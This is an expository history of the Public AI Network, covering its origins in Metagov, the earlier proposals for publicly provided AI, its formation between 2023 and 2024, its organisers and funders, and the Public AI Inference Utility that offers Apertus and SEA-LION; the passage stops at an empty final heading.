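# The Public AI Network: how it formed in 2023 and 2024, and its ties to Metagov

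## Metagov and the idea of public AI before the network

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers, technologists and policy advocates who want public bodies to provide artificial intelligence as infrastructure, much as they provide libraries and water. Aspen Digital, which helped to build the network, reports in *Two Years of Public AI* (2025) that it began with conversations among a few people in summer 2023, launched publicly at the Library of Congress in August 2024, and had over 350 members by October 2025. The network came to be based at Metagov, a nonprofit research community that had worked mostly on other subjects. Its central idea had circulated since at least 2019 in newspaper essays, a plan that Congress commissioned and a British debate about national language models.

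### A research community for online self-government

Metagov, short for the Metagovernance Project, studies how people make rules for themselves on the internet, whether on a game server, in an open-source software project, or on a user-run social network. Its founding statement, which Metagov still reproduces in its own history, starts from the point that users can set up only the institutions that a platform's software permits. For example, if the software lets one administrator delete anybody's account, the members cannot prevent this by voting. The founders used "metagovernance" to mean both enabling or constraining the institutions that users can create and governing how separate institutions, such as chat groups, open-source communities or courts, deal with one another.

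Sources differ on Metagov's founding. OpenCommons' *Metagov*, a wiki directory entry, gives 1 January 2020 as the founding date and lists Joshua Tan as the only founder. Metagov's own account starts in 2019, when Tan was the teaching assistant for "Governing Virtual Worlds", a Harvard Law School seminar taught by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Tan and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, took their idea for Metagov to Lessig, to another guest lecturer, Primavera De Filippi, and to Kang's mentor, Joi Ito. They first planned a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and the MIT Media Lab, but in January 2020 Metagov became an independent nonprofit. Tan, Kang, De Filippi and Lessig formed the first board, and Tan was executive director. Eugene Leventhal, previously operations director, became executive director in 2023, and Liz Barry followed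 in 2024.

The early projects were about tools and rules for online groups. The paper "Modular Politics" outlines what its writers called a governance layer for the internet. In a profile on a grants platform, Metagov names the paper and the Harvard course as its starting point, and describes modular governance as a set of units that each community can adapt to its own needs. For instance, a group might combine a ready-made voting procedure with a ready-made appeals panel.

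PolicyKit is software that automatically carries out the policies a community writes in it. Metagov developed it with the University of Washington, and Metagov participants use it to propose and vote on new seminars. DAOstar, a third project, writes technical standards for DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), which are groups that manage shared money or software through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. These standards are agreed data formats that let a tool made for one DAO also read another's records.

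### How Metagov takes in projects

Very little of this work depends on a central staff. Metagov holds a public seminar every Wednesday. In the grants profile, it reported having hosted more than 100 of them and having nearly 900 members in its online community. To join, newcomers only have to fill in a survey, after which they receive an invitation to the group's Slack, a chat workspace where most of the coordination happens. Metagov encourages them to attend an orientation call but does not require it. Most people in the Metagov directory are labeled "participant", and many list an employer or a project of their own outside Metagov.

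Research directors, of whom there were thirteen at the time of the profile, have more responsibility. Metagov says its research rests on these directors "and their grant-funded projects". A director brings a subject and looks for grants to fund it, and the directors meet once a month to coordinate. Several hold university posts, including Lessig at Harvard and Amy Zhang at the University of Washington, so Metagov presumably does not have to pay their main salaries.

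A fiscal sponsor is a registered nonprofit that receives and manages money, such as grants, for a project with no legal entity of its own. According to Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that sponsors outside teams, the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, handles salaries and expenses, files the returns and sees that the money serves a charitable purpose.

DAOstar, for example, lists Metagov as its "fiscal host" on Open Collective, a website where groups publish their budgets. So do Atlas Computing, a project on human governance of AI, and the Grant Innovation Lab, which studies grant programmes. According to its page, DAOstar has raised about $646,000 and spent $562,000. Metagov gave $137,000, roughly a fifth of the money raised, starting in May 2022. The other large organisational donors on the page all started in May 2024 or later, so Metagov seems to have kept the project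 going with its own money for about two years before substantial outside funding arrived.

A new project could join such a body without incorporating, recruiting a board or applying for charitable status. Its organisers could find collaborators on the Slack, try out the idea in a seminar and, once a funder was interested, have the grant paid to Metagov. A project could also join before it had a funder, since "pending funding" is one of the standard status labels on Metagov's project list. However, a guide for nonprofits from Northeastern University School of Law (2025) advises projects to compare sponsors' fees and warns that some sponsors keep significant oversight of a project's activities and restrict how it may use its funds, while others leave it more autonomy.

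Most of these descriptions of Metagov date from 2024 or later, and the arrangements in summer 2023 may have been even looser. Joining is also easy, which limits what anyone can infer from Metagov's name on a project. The list of about forty entries includes "Public AI", described as "a new political economy for AI", along with a fiction prize and a history of governance in live-action role-playing games.

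### Proposals for public AI, 2019 to June 2023

A small literature on who should build and own AI had meanwhile appeared outside Metagov. Some of the network's early participants later listed forerunners of public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), which has Tan among its four authors. The paper traces support for the idea to a New York Times essay of November 2019, and also cites an American plan for shared research computing and British proposals for a national chatbot.

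The 2019 essay was *Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone*, by Gansky, Martin and Sitaraman (2019). Ben Gansky and Michael Martin worked at Free Machine, a nonprofit that promotes civic participation in technology policy. Ganesh Sitaraman was a law professor at Vanderbilt University and a longtime adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren. They argued that AI systems need a great deal of data, which the large technology companies collect by watching their users, so start-ups, cities and nonprofits come to depend on those companies.

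Gansky and colleagues proposed three remedies. The first was a public pool of federal, state and local government data, open to registered and vetted users. Weather records could be released in a form ready for training AI. Users would access sensitive records through an interface that hid people's identities, and the rules would forbid targeted advertising and discriminatory uses. The second remedy was more public money for research, because companies fund the research that is profitable. The third was to extend the government's own AI work, then mostly military, to health, transport and energy. Gansky and colleagues acknowledged that these measures would not stop the companies from gathering data, but said they would give others the means to compete. Their plan, written three years before ChatGPT, did not centre on a general-purpose model that the public could use.

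Computing power was the other scarce input. In spring 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence called for a public-private task force to open up AI research. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) gave the example of Google's Meena chatbot, which took nearly $1.5 million of computing to train, far beyond most academic budgets. Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and a twelve-member task force began work on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in June 2021.

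The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), delivered in January of that year, proposed giving American researchers and students access to computers, datasets, software and training through a single portal. Universities, nonprofits, start-ups and small businesses would qualify. The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would fund the resources themselves, in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current. An independent operating body would run the system day to day, while partner providers would supply most of the hardware as a service. NAIRR was thus planned as public infrastructure for people who build and study AI, and it included no chatbot for the general public.

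In Britain, the argument was about national independence. The government's advisory AI Council urged ministers to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models, the systems that learn from text to write text. In *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022), the council warned that without it the country risked leaving overseas companies in control of an important technology. The name "BritGPT" came in February 2023, when Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer of the telecoms company BT, told a parliamentary committee that Britain was in an AI arms race and needed to build one, as Tech Monitor reported. Haydn Belfield then proposed both BritGPT and a "Great British Cloud" in a policy paper for the group Labour for the Long Term, the paper Vincent and colleagues cite.

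BritGPT went further than NAIRR by proposing a finished model, not only the means to make one, but it was vaguer about the public's role. A British model protected from foreign ownership would not necessarily be open to every resident or accountable to them. Some critics also doubted that the plan was worth pursuing. Lionel Tarassenko, a machine-learning pioneer in the House of Lords, later dismissed the idea of a bespoke model for the public sector, according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*.

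The fullest case for public provision came from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. That April, they and the political scientist Henry Farrell had already suggested a government-built "public option" for AI in a Slate article, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (2023). A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones and sets a baseline for price and quality. For example, anyone can send a parcel through the postal service, so a private courier has to offer something at least as good to win the business. Schneier uses the same comparison in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*. The term is also connected to the 2019 essay, because Sitaraman published *The Public Option* with Anne Alstott that same year, according to the author biographies in a paper with Pascal (2024).

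In June 2023 Schneier and Sanders made the argument in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, published in Foreign Policy. They wanted Congress to move from regulating private AI to developing public AI, through a federal programme that would fund and direct the building of "widely reusable models in the public interest". Training one competitive model cost more than $100 million in computing, which most organisations could not afford but governments could. Chips, data centres and consumer applications could stay private, and small businesses and nonprofits could build on the public model.

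They also argued against the alternatives. They said that if the government licensed models from technology companies, it would not see in detail how the models worked or were trained. They thought the NAIRR plan would mostly benefit Big Tech and did not address public ownership and oversight. This criticism has some merit, because much of the NAIRR budget would have gone to outside providers, although the task force had been asked to widen access to research, not to create a public model. Schneier and Sanders also answered the objection that a public model might be worse and slower to improve. They argued that broad access would be worth the loss, and cited open-source software as evidence that private firms were not always the most inventive.

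Finally, they addressed the free models that nonprofits and universities had begun to release. They welcomed these models but did not accept them as a substitute, because donors and leaders change; OpenAI, they pointed out, had itself started as a nonprofit. People now usually call such models open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, or weights, whether or not the makers also publish the data and training code. One example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team behind UK-LLM, a British project that began in 2023 as BritLLM, used it and another open-weight model to translate training data into Welsh, according to the Gen AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services*.

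Someone has to run a downloaded model before the public can use it. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every answer takes computing hardware and costs money. Vincent and colleagues wrote later in 2023 that a model "with the same weights may be public, private, or open-source", depending on who provides it and on what terms. Metagov is now the parent organisation of a nonprofit project, listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide as the *Public AI Inference Utility*, that builds products around models from public projects in Switzerland, Singapore and elsewhere.

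The Public AI Network (2024) wrote in the first footnote of its white paper that, "to our knowledge", Schneier and Sanders coined the phrase "Public AI" in their Foreign Policy essay. The credit is fair but generous, because they used the phrase only in passing, without capitals or a definition, and called what they wanted a public option. When the Berkman Klein Center (2023) publicised the essay, it introduced both men as its affiliates. Metagov's founders had once hoped to base their project at the same Harvard centre, but this does not prove that they were in contact with Schneier and Sanders. The people who turned the phrase into a name and a programme began talking to one another that same summer.

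## How the network formed between summer 2023 and August 2024

The network went from a conversation at a campsite to a launch event at the Library of Congress in about fourteen months. The only account that connects the events of the first months comes from Aspen Digital, which wrote it in October 2025 and was not yet involved when the earliest of those events took place. Newsletters, event listings and a conference paper from the time confirm many of the dates, but not what people said to one another.

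### Two gatherings in summer 2023

According to Aspen Digital, the conversation about public AI began at DWeb Camp between Joshua Tan of Metagov, SJ Klein of the Concordance Project, and Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for an open internet. Each had been working separately on part of what became the network. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, runs the camp as a retreat for people who want a less centralised web. DWeb Camp (2023) lists it as running from 21 to 25 June at Camp Navarro, in the Californian redwoods. Foreign Policy had published Schneier and Sanders's essay, which used the phrase "public AI", on 12 June, nine days before the camp opened. Aspen Digital does not say whether the three had read it.

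Metagov (2023) reported in its July newsletter that it had sponsored the camp and worked with OpenAI and others to curate some of the sessions on governance and AI. Internet Archive's *DWeb Camp* (2023) describes a game in which eight campers had to name a community, choose its purpose and agree on a first action while a language model rewrote their posts. They eventually revolted against deciding by consensus. In another session, the hosts asked campers to imagine a communally owned internet, and heard a lot of dystopian fiction and reminiscing but few hopes for the future. Neither session focused on publicly provided AI.

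Tan, Garcia and Klein met again at AI Palace, a week-long gathering at Bückeburg Palace in northern Germany. The event list on the Public AI Network's GitHub page dates it to 3–10 July, starting eight days after the camp closed, while Aspen Digital places it "later that summer". Aspen Digital reports that they built the foundation there for the white paper that the network published the following year.

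The other guests had probably not come to discuss public AI. Before the event, attendees collected their questions in a shared document, *AI Palace 2023* (2023). Many asked how AI start-ups could make money, whether open and decentralised approaches were viable, and whether a leaked Google memo was right about the strength of open-source AI. They mentioned government as a regulator and as a possible source of grants. Nobody used the phrase "public AI", and the closest question was how to design new institutions "with and for advanced AI". The attendees expected the questions to change a good deal before the workshop, so the list is weak evidence of what they discussed there, but it does suggest that the three brought the subject with them.

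### A name and a shared document, autumn 2023

In September the organisers began to present the idea to others. On 13 September, Garcia spoke on a panel about generative AI and culture at New York University's Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy. The centre released the panel as Engelberg Center Live's *GenAI the creativity cycle*. On 14 September the centre hosted a "Public AI Seminar", which the network counts among its events.

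A week later, on 21 September, the DWeb community held an online meeting about ethical paths for AI. DWeb's *Join us in exploring ethical futures for AI* (2023), the announcement, listed Tan as a speaker, but in the recording, DWeb's *AI* (2023), Garcia speaks for about twenty minutes under the title "Public AI". This small change suggests that within three months of the camp at least two people could present the same idea under the same name. The meeting also covered other approaches, including OpenRAIL, a family of licences that restrict harmful uses of openly released models.

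The shared working document came next. The network calls it "where it all began" on its GitHub page and still invites anyone to edit it. Vincent and colleagues cite it in their November paper as the work of "multiple authors", dated October 2023, at publicai.network. Aspen Digital dates the Slack group to the same autumn. Until then, people had to attend the gathering in the forest or the one in the palace to take part. With the document and the Slack group, others could read the case for public AI, add to it and find participants online.

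London became a second centre. On 17 October the organisers held the first of three "Public & Civic AI" socials at Newspeak House, a meeting place for people working on technology and politics. The second, on 16 November, drew 55 people, according to Metagov's *Public & Civic AI Social* (2023). The organisers planned to discuss what a public option for AI would mean, whether people were content with how AI was being governed, and how the British debate looked "from ARIA to BritGPT" (ARIA is the government's agency for high-risk research). Guests could also sign up to give a short talk. Tan organised the evening with Brandon Jackson of Metagov, the writer Laurie Penny, and Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, the foreign-policy institute. Jackson and Krasodomski later co-wrote the white paper.

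The listing for that evening describes it as a Metagov event and doesn't mention a network. In the paper they took to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Vincent and colleagues wrote of an "ongoing effort" to develop public AI, thanked participants in "various public AI-related discussions" and sent readers to the website. They didn't describe a coalition or its members either. The network also lists a "Public AI Dinner Party" at the conference on 14 December. By the end of 2023 there was a name, a website, a document, a chat group and a series of events on two continents, but apparently nobody had the job of coordinating them.

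### Money for coordination

That changed through Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute. B Cavello, its director of emerging technologies, had heard about the work as a member of Metagov's board and started contributing. In late 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation gave Aspen Digital support for "building coalitions for impact in under-resourced AI policy areas". Aspen Digital says it then chose to apply this money to public AI, but does not state the amount.

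Its staff began by interviewing people in the young network about what they needed most. Many, in quite different settings, asked for what Aspen Digital calls community infrastructure, meaning someone to help with strategy, fill gaps in project management and make clear who was doing what. For example, two members might each prepare a grant application on the same subject without knowing it, and a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere is unlikely to find out in time.

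Aspen Digital responded by bringing the core members together every week. Its staff wrote agendas, ran meetings and strategy calls, and helped coordinate grant applications. It later called this work "unglamorous" but worth the effort. Aspen Digital had a grant to build coalitions, which gave it an interest in finding that one was needed, and it does not report how many people it interviewed. But there is some other evidence that coordination was needed. At a seminar in February 2024, participants proposed a weekly newsletter "to coordinate all the different people talking about this idea", because one of them had missed New York's announcement of Empire AI, a publicly backed computing project.

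### The first seminar series, January and February 2024

The seminar was the first sustained activity after the Rockefeller support arrived. Tan, Cavello and Krasodomski organised it, and Tan and Klein opened it with an introduction to its aims, according to Public AI Network's *Introductions & goals of the seminar* (2024). The schedule in Public AI Network's *Public AI Seminar* has eight speakers over seven Tuesdays:

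| Date (2024) | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Bruce Schneier | A public option for AI |
| 16 January | Diane Coyle | Public options for tech |
| 23 January | Rick Stevens | Case study: AuroraGPT |
| 23 January | Hannah O'Rourke | Case study: BritGPT |
| 6 February | Julia Angwin | The politics of AI |
| 13 February | Ganesh Sitaraman | Antimonopoly and industrial organization |
| 20 February | David Eaves | Lessons from digital public infrastructure |
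| 27 February | Lawrence Lessig | Regulability of AI |

Schneier and Sitaraman had argued for public AI before the network existed, and Lessig had served on Metagov's first board. The others had experience with particular projects, public services and politics.

The organisers published summaries of three sessions, which Zoom's software had generated. They removed most of the names and warned readers that the text might contain errors. The summaries are a fair guide to the topics discussed, but they don't reliably show who held which view. The file for 27 February opens with a recap about digital identity and benefit payments, which fits Eaves's subject from the week before much better than Lessig's.

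On 23 January, participants at the seminar compared a project under way with one that was still a proposal. In Public AI Network's *Meeting summary for Public AI Seminar (01/23/2024)* (2024), Stevens describes AuroraGPT, a model for scientific work that Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, was developing from unclassified scientific data. He planned to make the models available, first to the partners building the system, but the details were still under discussion. Participants pointed out that giving the public access to infrastructure for training AI would be expensive, and that publishers keep many scientific papers closed. They also saw a gap between what technologists imagine and what the law instructs civil servants to do. AuroraGPT was being built in a government laboratory with public money, but it was not yet public AI in the organisers' sense because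 the public could not use it.

O'Rourke then spoke about the politics of BritGPT. She said lawmakers lacked technical knowledge, lobbying was uneven, and few politicians saw AI as an election issue. She thought the proposal could draw on a wish for national reconstruction and for a stronger state role in the market. In the discussion, participants said the more pressing need was concrete uses in public services. They also worried about surveillance and automated decisions by the state, risks that public ownership does not remove.

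The 13 February session covered competition and public opinion. According to the Public AI Network's *Meeting summary for Public AI Seminar (2/13/2024)* (2024), participants discussed publicly run cloud and data services and the case for regulating industries, such as cloud computing, where high capital costs and network effects favour a few large firms. They thought a public option had to be good, since a poor one would create a two-tier system. One participant presented polling in which most Americans supported publicly funded technology and having AI experts in government. In another result, one political group seemed to prefer hearing about public AI in terms of competition. The participants wanted more polling, partly to test whether an argument from values would polarise the debate. They also proposed a study of twenty things that public AI would improve. Two participants stressed that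 the group, which had put its working document online four months earlier, still had to define "public AI" and "public option".

Lessig's session on 27 February was gloomier. Public AI Network's *Meeting summary for Public AI Seminar (2/27/2024)* (2024) reports an argument that American free-speech law developed under different technical conditions, and that treating code as speech now exposes almost any digital regulation to a constitutional challenge. The proposed remedy was to ask how the law would handle the same conduct in a physical place. Participants also discussed using citizen assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on an issue, to protect democratic decisions from manipulation by media and AI. Someone called public AI a crucial component of regulation. The discussion ended with the forthcoming white paper, so the network was working towards a joint publication by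 the last day of the series.

The series also gave the organisers a group of prominent people to consult. In the white paper's acknowledgements, the Public AI Network thanks all eight speakers for their "support, contributions, and feedback".

### The launch at the Library of Congress

The network held a workshop called "Public Visions for AI" at Newspeak House in March. In July its organisers returned to Bückeburg for a second AI Palace and then held a social at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. A second seminar series started in August. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke on the 13th about a network of publicly funded AI laboratories. The white paper is dated 10 August 2024, and according to its version history, the network first released it for the Library of Congress event.

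The event took place in Washington on 14 August, from 9 am to 4 pm. Aspen Digital's *Building a More Public AI Ecosystem* (2024) lists Aspen Digital, the Library of Congress, Metagov and the network as hosts. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the event. Attendance was by invitation, and Aspen Digital later counted 79 people from over 60 organisations.

Lessig gave the opening keynote, on "why this is the moment for public AI". Four short talks followed, by Julia Lane of New York University, Beth Noveck of Northeastern University, Carolyn Dee of the New York governor's office and Robert Underwood of Argonne, the laboratory behind AuroraGPT. Cavello then moderated a panel of officials from the National Science Foundation, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for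 the federal government. The guests spent much of the remaining time in discussion.

At this event, the hosts made the case for public AI to officials who ran federal programmes. This was the main difference from earlier events, which had mostly gathered researchers, technologists and campaigners. The hosts presented the event as building on existing work, such as the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, and hoped to lay a foundation for "viable public alternatives and complements to private AI systems". Aspen Digital does not report any commitment from the agencies. Its history also mentions a salon dinner with investors alongside the launch, but Aspen Digital's *Salon Dinner on the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2024) places the dinner in San Francisco on 3 December.

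### Was the network founded in 2023 or 2024?

The case that the network formed in 2024 rests on its launch and its white paper. The network already had a short statement of its aims and a working document that anyone could change, but the white paper set out its position at length and under the network's own name. The launch is weaker evidence, because Aspen Digital's event page from the time does not describe the day as a launch, and that description comes from a history from a year later. The page also lists the network as a host, so it almost certainly existed already.

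Better evidence supports 2023 as the founding date. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Network* (2024), a directory entry added on 9 May 2024, gives that year. The entry is not fully independent, since its description of the network, including a list of three aims, matches the network's own wording almost exactly. But it does show that the 2023 date was in use three months before the launch. In the white paper, the network thanks its extended membership for contributions "over the past year", which also points to 2023.

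The Public AI Network's start date depends on what counts as founding. If a first conversation is enough, the network began at DWeb Camp on 21–25 June 2023, according to Aspen Digital's recollection two years later. The network's own event list omits DWeb Camp and starts with AI Palace on 3 July. If founding requires a shared project that outsiders could find and join, the date is October 2023, when the working document was online at publicai.network, as Vincent and colleagues confirmed within weeks. If the members also had to see themselves as a network, the date is no later than the seminar of 13 February 2024, by which time participants were using that word. The network seems to have had no registration of its own that would settle the date. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Google Group* (2024) lists Metagov as the parent organisation of the network's mailing list.

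The best-supported founding date is October 2023, the earliest point at which a document from the time shows a joint project with a public address. The launch followed in August 2024.

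## The organisers, hosts, funders and members

Almost everyone who organised the network also worked for another institution, such as a university, a think tank, a campaign group or Metagov. Those institutions ran its events, lent it staff and received the grants. Metagov was one of several such hosts. It is more closely tied to the Public AI Inference Utility, a free chat service that Tan and others launched in September 2025.

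### Joshua Tan and Nicholas Vincent

Tan connects more of these institutions than anyone else. A computer scientist with a doctorate from Oxford, he took part in the network's first conversations and co-wrote the 2023 paper and the white paper. He stayed at Metagov after it got a new executive director in 2023, and in September 2025 Metagov called him its research director. The Berkman Klein Center writes in its profile of him that he "leads product and strategy at the movement for public AI". This presumably refers to the Utility, since a movement doesn't normally have products.

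By 2026 Joshua Tan was also chief technology officer of Current AI, a partnership that funds and builds AI in the public interest. The Ash Center's *Joshua Tan*, a Harvard fellowship profile for 2026–27, calls him interim CTO, while the Berkman Klein Center leaves out "interim". The partnership began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In July 2025, while still looking for its first chief executive, Current AI said it had over $400 million in backing. It later hired Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In *Biography*, Bdeir describes Current AI as bringing together governments, foundations and the private sector. Current AI is much larger than anything the network has run, and its money is separate from the network's.

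Nicholas Vincent, an assistant professor of computing science at Simon Fraser University in Canada, came to public AI from research on data. In a CV from March 2026, he also lists himself as a research director at Metagov. Amy Zhang, another Metagov research director, was one of his two postdoctoral advisers. Vincent helped to organise both AI Palace gatherings, in 2023 and 2024, so he was involved almost from the start, though Aspen Digital's history does not name him.

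Vincent studies "data leverage", the power people have over technology companies because the companies' systems depend on data from the public. In a data strike, for example, users withhold or delete their data to make a recommendation system worse. They can also give their data to a competitor, which Vincent calls conscious data contribution. This tactic needs a competitor worth helping, and a public AI laboratory could be one. In April 2025, Vincent argued in his newsletter that a consortium of such laboratories could substantially improve how training data is priced.

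### The white paper's eight authors

The Public AI Network's white paper lists eight authors: Tan and Brandon Jackson of Metagov, B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman of the Aspen Institute, Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, SJ Klein of the Berkman Klein Center, Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, and Flynn Devine of Boundary Object Studio. The network says the paper does not represent the views of their institutions. Vincent, the first author of the 2023 paper, did not write the white paper but is one of 35 people its authors thank for support, contributions and feedback.

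The acknowledgements don't explain this, but the 2023 paper was for machine-learning researchers and the white paper was for policymakers. At least half of the white paper's authors came from policy organisations. Tan is the only person who co-wrote both papers. Tan's co-authors on the 2023 paper were Vincent, David Bau and Sarah Schwettmann. The white paper's acknowledgements include Schwettmann but not Bau.

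### How much of the network was Metagov's

Two of the white paper's eight authors list Metagov as their institution, and two list the Aspen Institute. Cavello sat on Metagov's board while working for Aspen, so three of the eight had a formal tie to Metagov.

Metagov was most involved in the first months, when its people helped run the London socials. From early 2024, Aspen Digital did much of the routine coordination. It also convened five in-person meetings over two years, co-hosted the second and third seminar series and helped write the white paper. Metagov, Aspen Digital and the Library of Congress co-hosted the launch.

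In early 2025, the Public AI Network thanked eight organisations on its website for "operational support": Metagov, Aspen Digital, Open Future, Public Knowledge, Code for Science and Society, Mozilla, the Internet Archive and Chatham House. It listed Metagov first but did not say what each had done. Some of their contributions are known from other sources. Public Knowledge employed Garcia and hosts a copy of the white paper. The Internet Archive ran the camp where the conversation started, and its European sister organisation worked with Aspen Digital on Public AI House, a gathering space in Paris during the 2025 summit. Open Future, a European think tank, also worked with Aspen Digital on its events in France that year.

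The network's legal position is less clear than the Utility's. The Utility's team, which calls itself Public AI, states in *About us* that Metagov is its fiscal sponsor. It calls the network a "sister project", wording that suggests the two are separate and does not place the network under Metagov. The Civic Tech Field Guide also lists Metagov as the Utility's parent organisation, but lists none for the network. This is weak evidence, because nobody has changed the network's entry since May 2024 and the field may have been left blank.

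On the other hand, Metagov's profile on the grants platform lists "Public AI" among its own projects and credits it with the network's weekly seminar series. The directory also lists Metagov as the parent of the network's mailing list. However, people in this circle use "Public AI" for the idea, the network and the Utility, so the name's appearance on a project list does not establish who is legally responsible for what.

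The network is most likely an informal coalition with no legal entity of its own, whose member organisations hold money and sign contracts for it when needed. Metagov is one of those organisations and the legal home of the Utility, but no known document makes it the legal home of the network. Even Klein's own project, a plan for an atlas of knowledge called Concordance, has a different sponsor. Code for Science & Society's *Projects* lists it in that organisation's fiscal sponsorship programme.

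### Who paid

The Rockefeller Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of data and AI for public benefit, supported Aspen Digital's work on public AI. Their money paid for coordination and events. Aspen Digital thanks both foundations but does not publish the amounts or say how much went to staff.

The second stream of funding paid for the Utility and went through Metagov. Its funders are Mozilla; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; and the Center for Cultural Innovation, which supports artists. The Utility's team does not give amounts either. Of the three, only Mozilla is also known to have supported the network. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, co-wrote a 2025 paper on public AI in Canada with Vincent.

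None of these funders is a government. The network campaigns for public investment, but philanthropy has paid for the campaign, as it does for most advocacy. The Utility differs because it provides a service and would need steady funding to continue.

### What membership means

Aspen Digital counted over 350 members in October 2025 but did not define a member. The figure probably refers to the Slack group, which the network uses to connect people from public AI projects, think tanks and civil society groups. In early 2025, the network's website invited newcomers to sign up for the newsletter, join the mailing list or get in touch, with no mention of a fee, vote or elected board. Members can therefore include both weekly organisers and people who joined a chat group but never wrote in it.

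A smaller group of core members does the regular work and meets weekly. In September 2025 the network added a quarterly online call, which it described in *Public AI Q3 Quarterly Call* as "a bigger, splashier sibling to our weekly meetings". Anyone could register, and 74 people attended, which would be about a fifth of the membership if all of them were members. The agenda included three-minute talks, a review of a map of the network and time to find collaborators.

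Aspen Digital also reports that it convened over 150 people from over 100 organisations at its five in-person meetings. Perhaps half of these guests came to the launch, including federal officials who spoke on a panel. Because the figure counts guests, it is better evidence of how many institutions heard the case for public AI than of how many joined the network.

Aspen Digital says it had trouble tracking what came out of the meetings. It usually surveyed participants straight afterwards, when few collaborations could have begun, and now recommends surveying them again after three to six months. It found over 20 references to the white paper in academic publications, civil society papers and blog posts.

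The early members, meaning those with a documented role in 2023, were Tan, Garcia, Klein, Vincent, Jackson, Krasodomski and the writer Laurie Penny. Cavello started contributing around the end of that year. Tursman and Devine had joined by August 2024, when their names appeared on the white paper, but may have been active earlier.

Other people became involved after the network had formed. UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism* describes Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as "a 2025 Public AI Fellow". Joseph Low, a research engineer, became the Utility's technical lead, and Katherine Gorman handled its communications from a Metagov email address. Luca Cominassi, a lawyer, was a Public AI Fellow at Metagov by November 2026. Most of these titles belong to the Utility or Metagov, so people working on public AI from 2025 were not necessarily working for the network.

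### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day Switzerland released its language model Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anyone may download Apertus and use it commercially, and its makers published how they trained it. But they released it without a web page where people could ask it questions. SwissCommunity's *apertus switzerland offers the world a romansh speaking ai model* explains that its makers meant it as source material for others to build on, and directs curious readers to the Utility's website.

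The Utility was meant to fill this gap. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) argues that national supercomputing centres can train good models but are not set up to answer the public's questions around the clock. When a user types a question into the Utility's chat page, a load balancer, which shares out requests, sends it to a computer cluster that a partner has donated. The cluster runs the model and returns the answer. The user doesn't need to know which country the cluster is in. The chat page builds on Open WebUI, an open-source program that Vincent had co-written a paper about.

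The Utility also offered SEA-LION, a model from Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's version could have its own standing instructions and look up answers in a national collection of documents, though the document lookup was still experimental. By default, the team did not use people's conversations for training.

In its first week the service had more than 15,000 users, over 300 developers and more than 40 volunteers, according to Public AI's own newsletter. Press coverage was heavy that week, and the figures don't show how many people came back. The service then became an official provider on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, where it offered developers free use.

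Tan, the project's lead maintainer, called the Utility "a clear example of what it means to treat AI as public infrastructure" in Public AI's press release *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025). The donors of computing power included public bodies in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia, as well as Amazon Web Services and two smaller cloud companies, Exoscale and Cudo Compute. Because the service depends partly on donations from companies such as Amazon, it is not yet a public utility in the way that a city's water supply is.

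Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, whose 2023 essay gave the network its phrase, made a similar point about the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that releases very open models. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), they observed that the institute relies on Google and Nvidia for computing and is not under public control. Both points apply at least partly to the Utility, which belongs to an American nonprofit and uses some corporate computing. Sanders and Schneier did not press the comparison, and they wrote warmly about the Utility.

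The team knew that donations would not last. It planned to combine them with advertising, paid tiers and, eventually, contributions from states. Another idea was to let people contribute data instead of money, much as volunteers contribute to Wikipedia. In February 2026 the Utility was still free to use through the chat page, and developers could build on it at a nominal cost.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and Sanders and Schneier estimated that the computing for it cost between $36 million and $100 million. They found that its scores on standard tests were close to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. The Utility could therefore show that a public model was available to everyone, but it could not match the quality of the leading companies' models.

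It is uncertain how much credit the network can take for the Utility. The white paper had called for public utilities that would serve consumers directly, and Tan helped to write the paper and build the Utility. But the Utility had its own team, sponsor and funders. Aspen Digital's history, published five weeks after the Utility opened, does not list it among the highlights of the network's first two years. The Utility grew out of the same circle of people, with Metagov as its base, but the network itself seems to have had little to do with running it.

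### The Swiss cooperative, the library pilot and Current AI's chatbot

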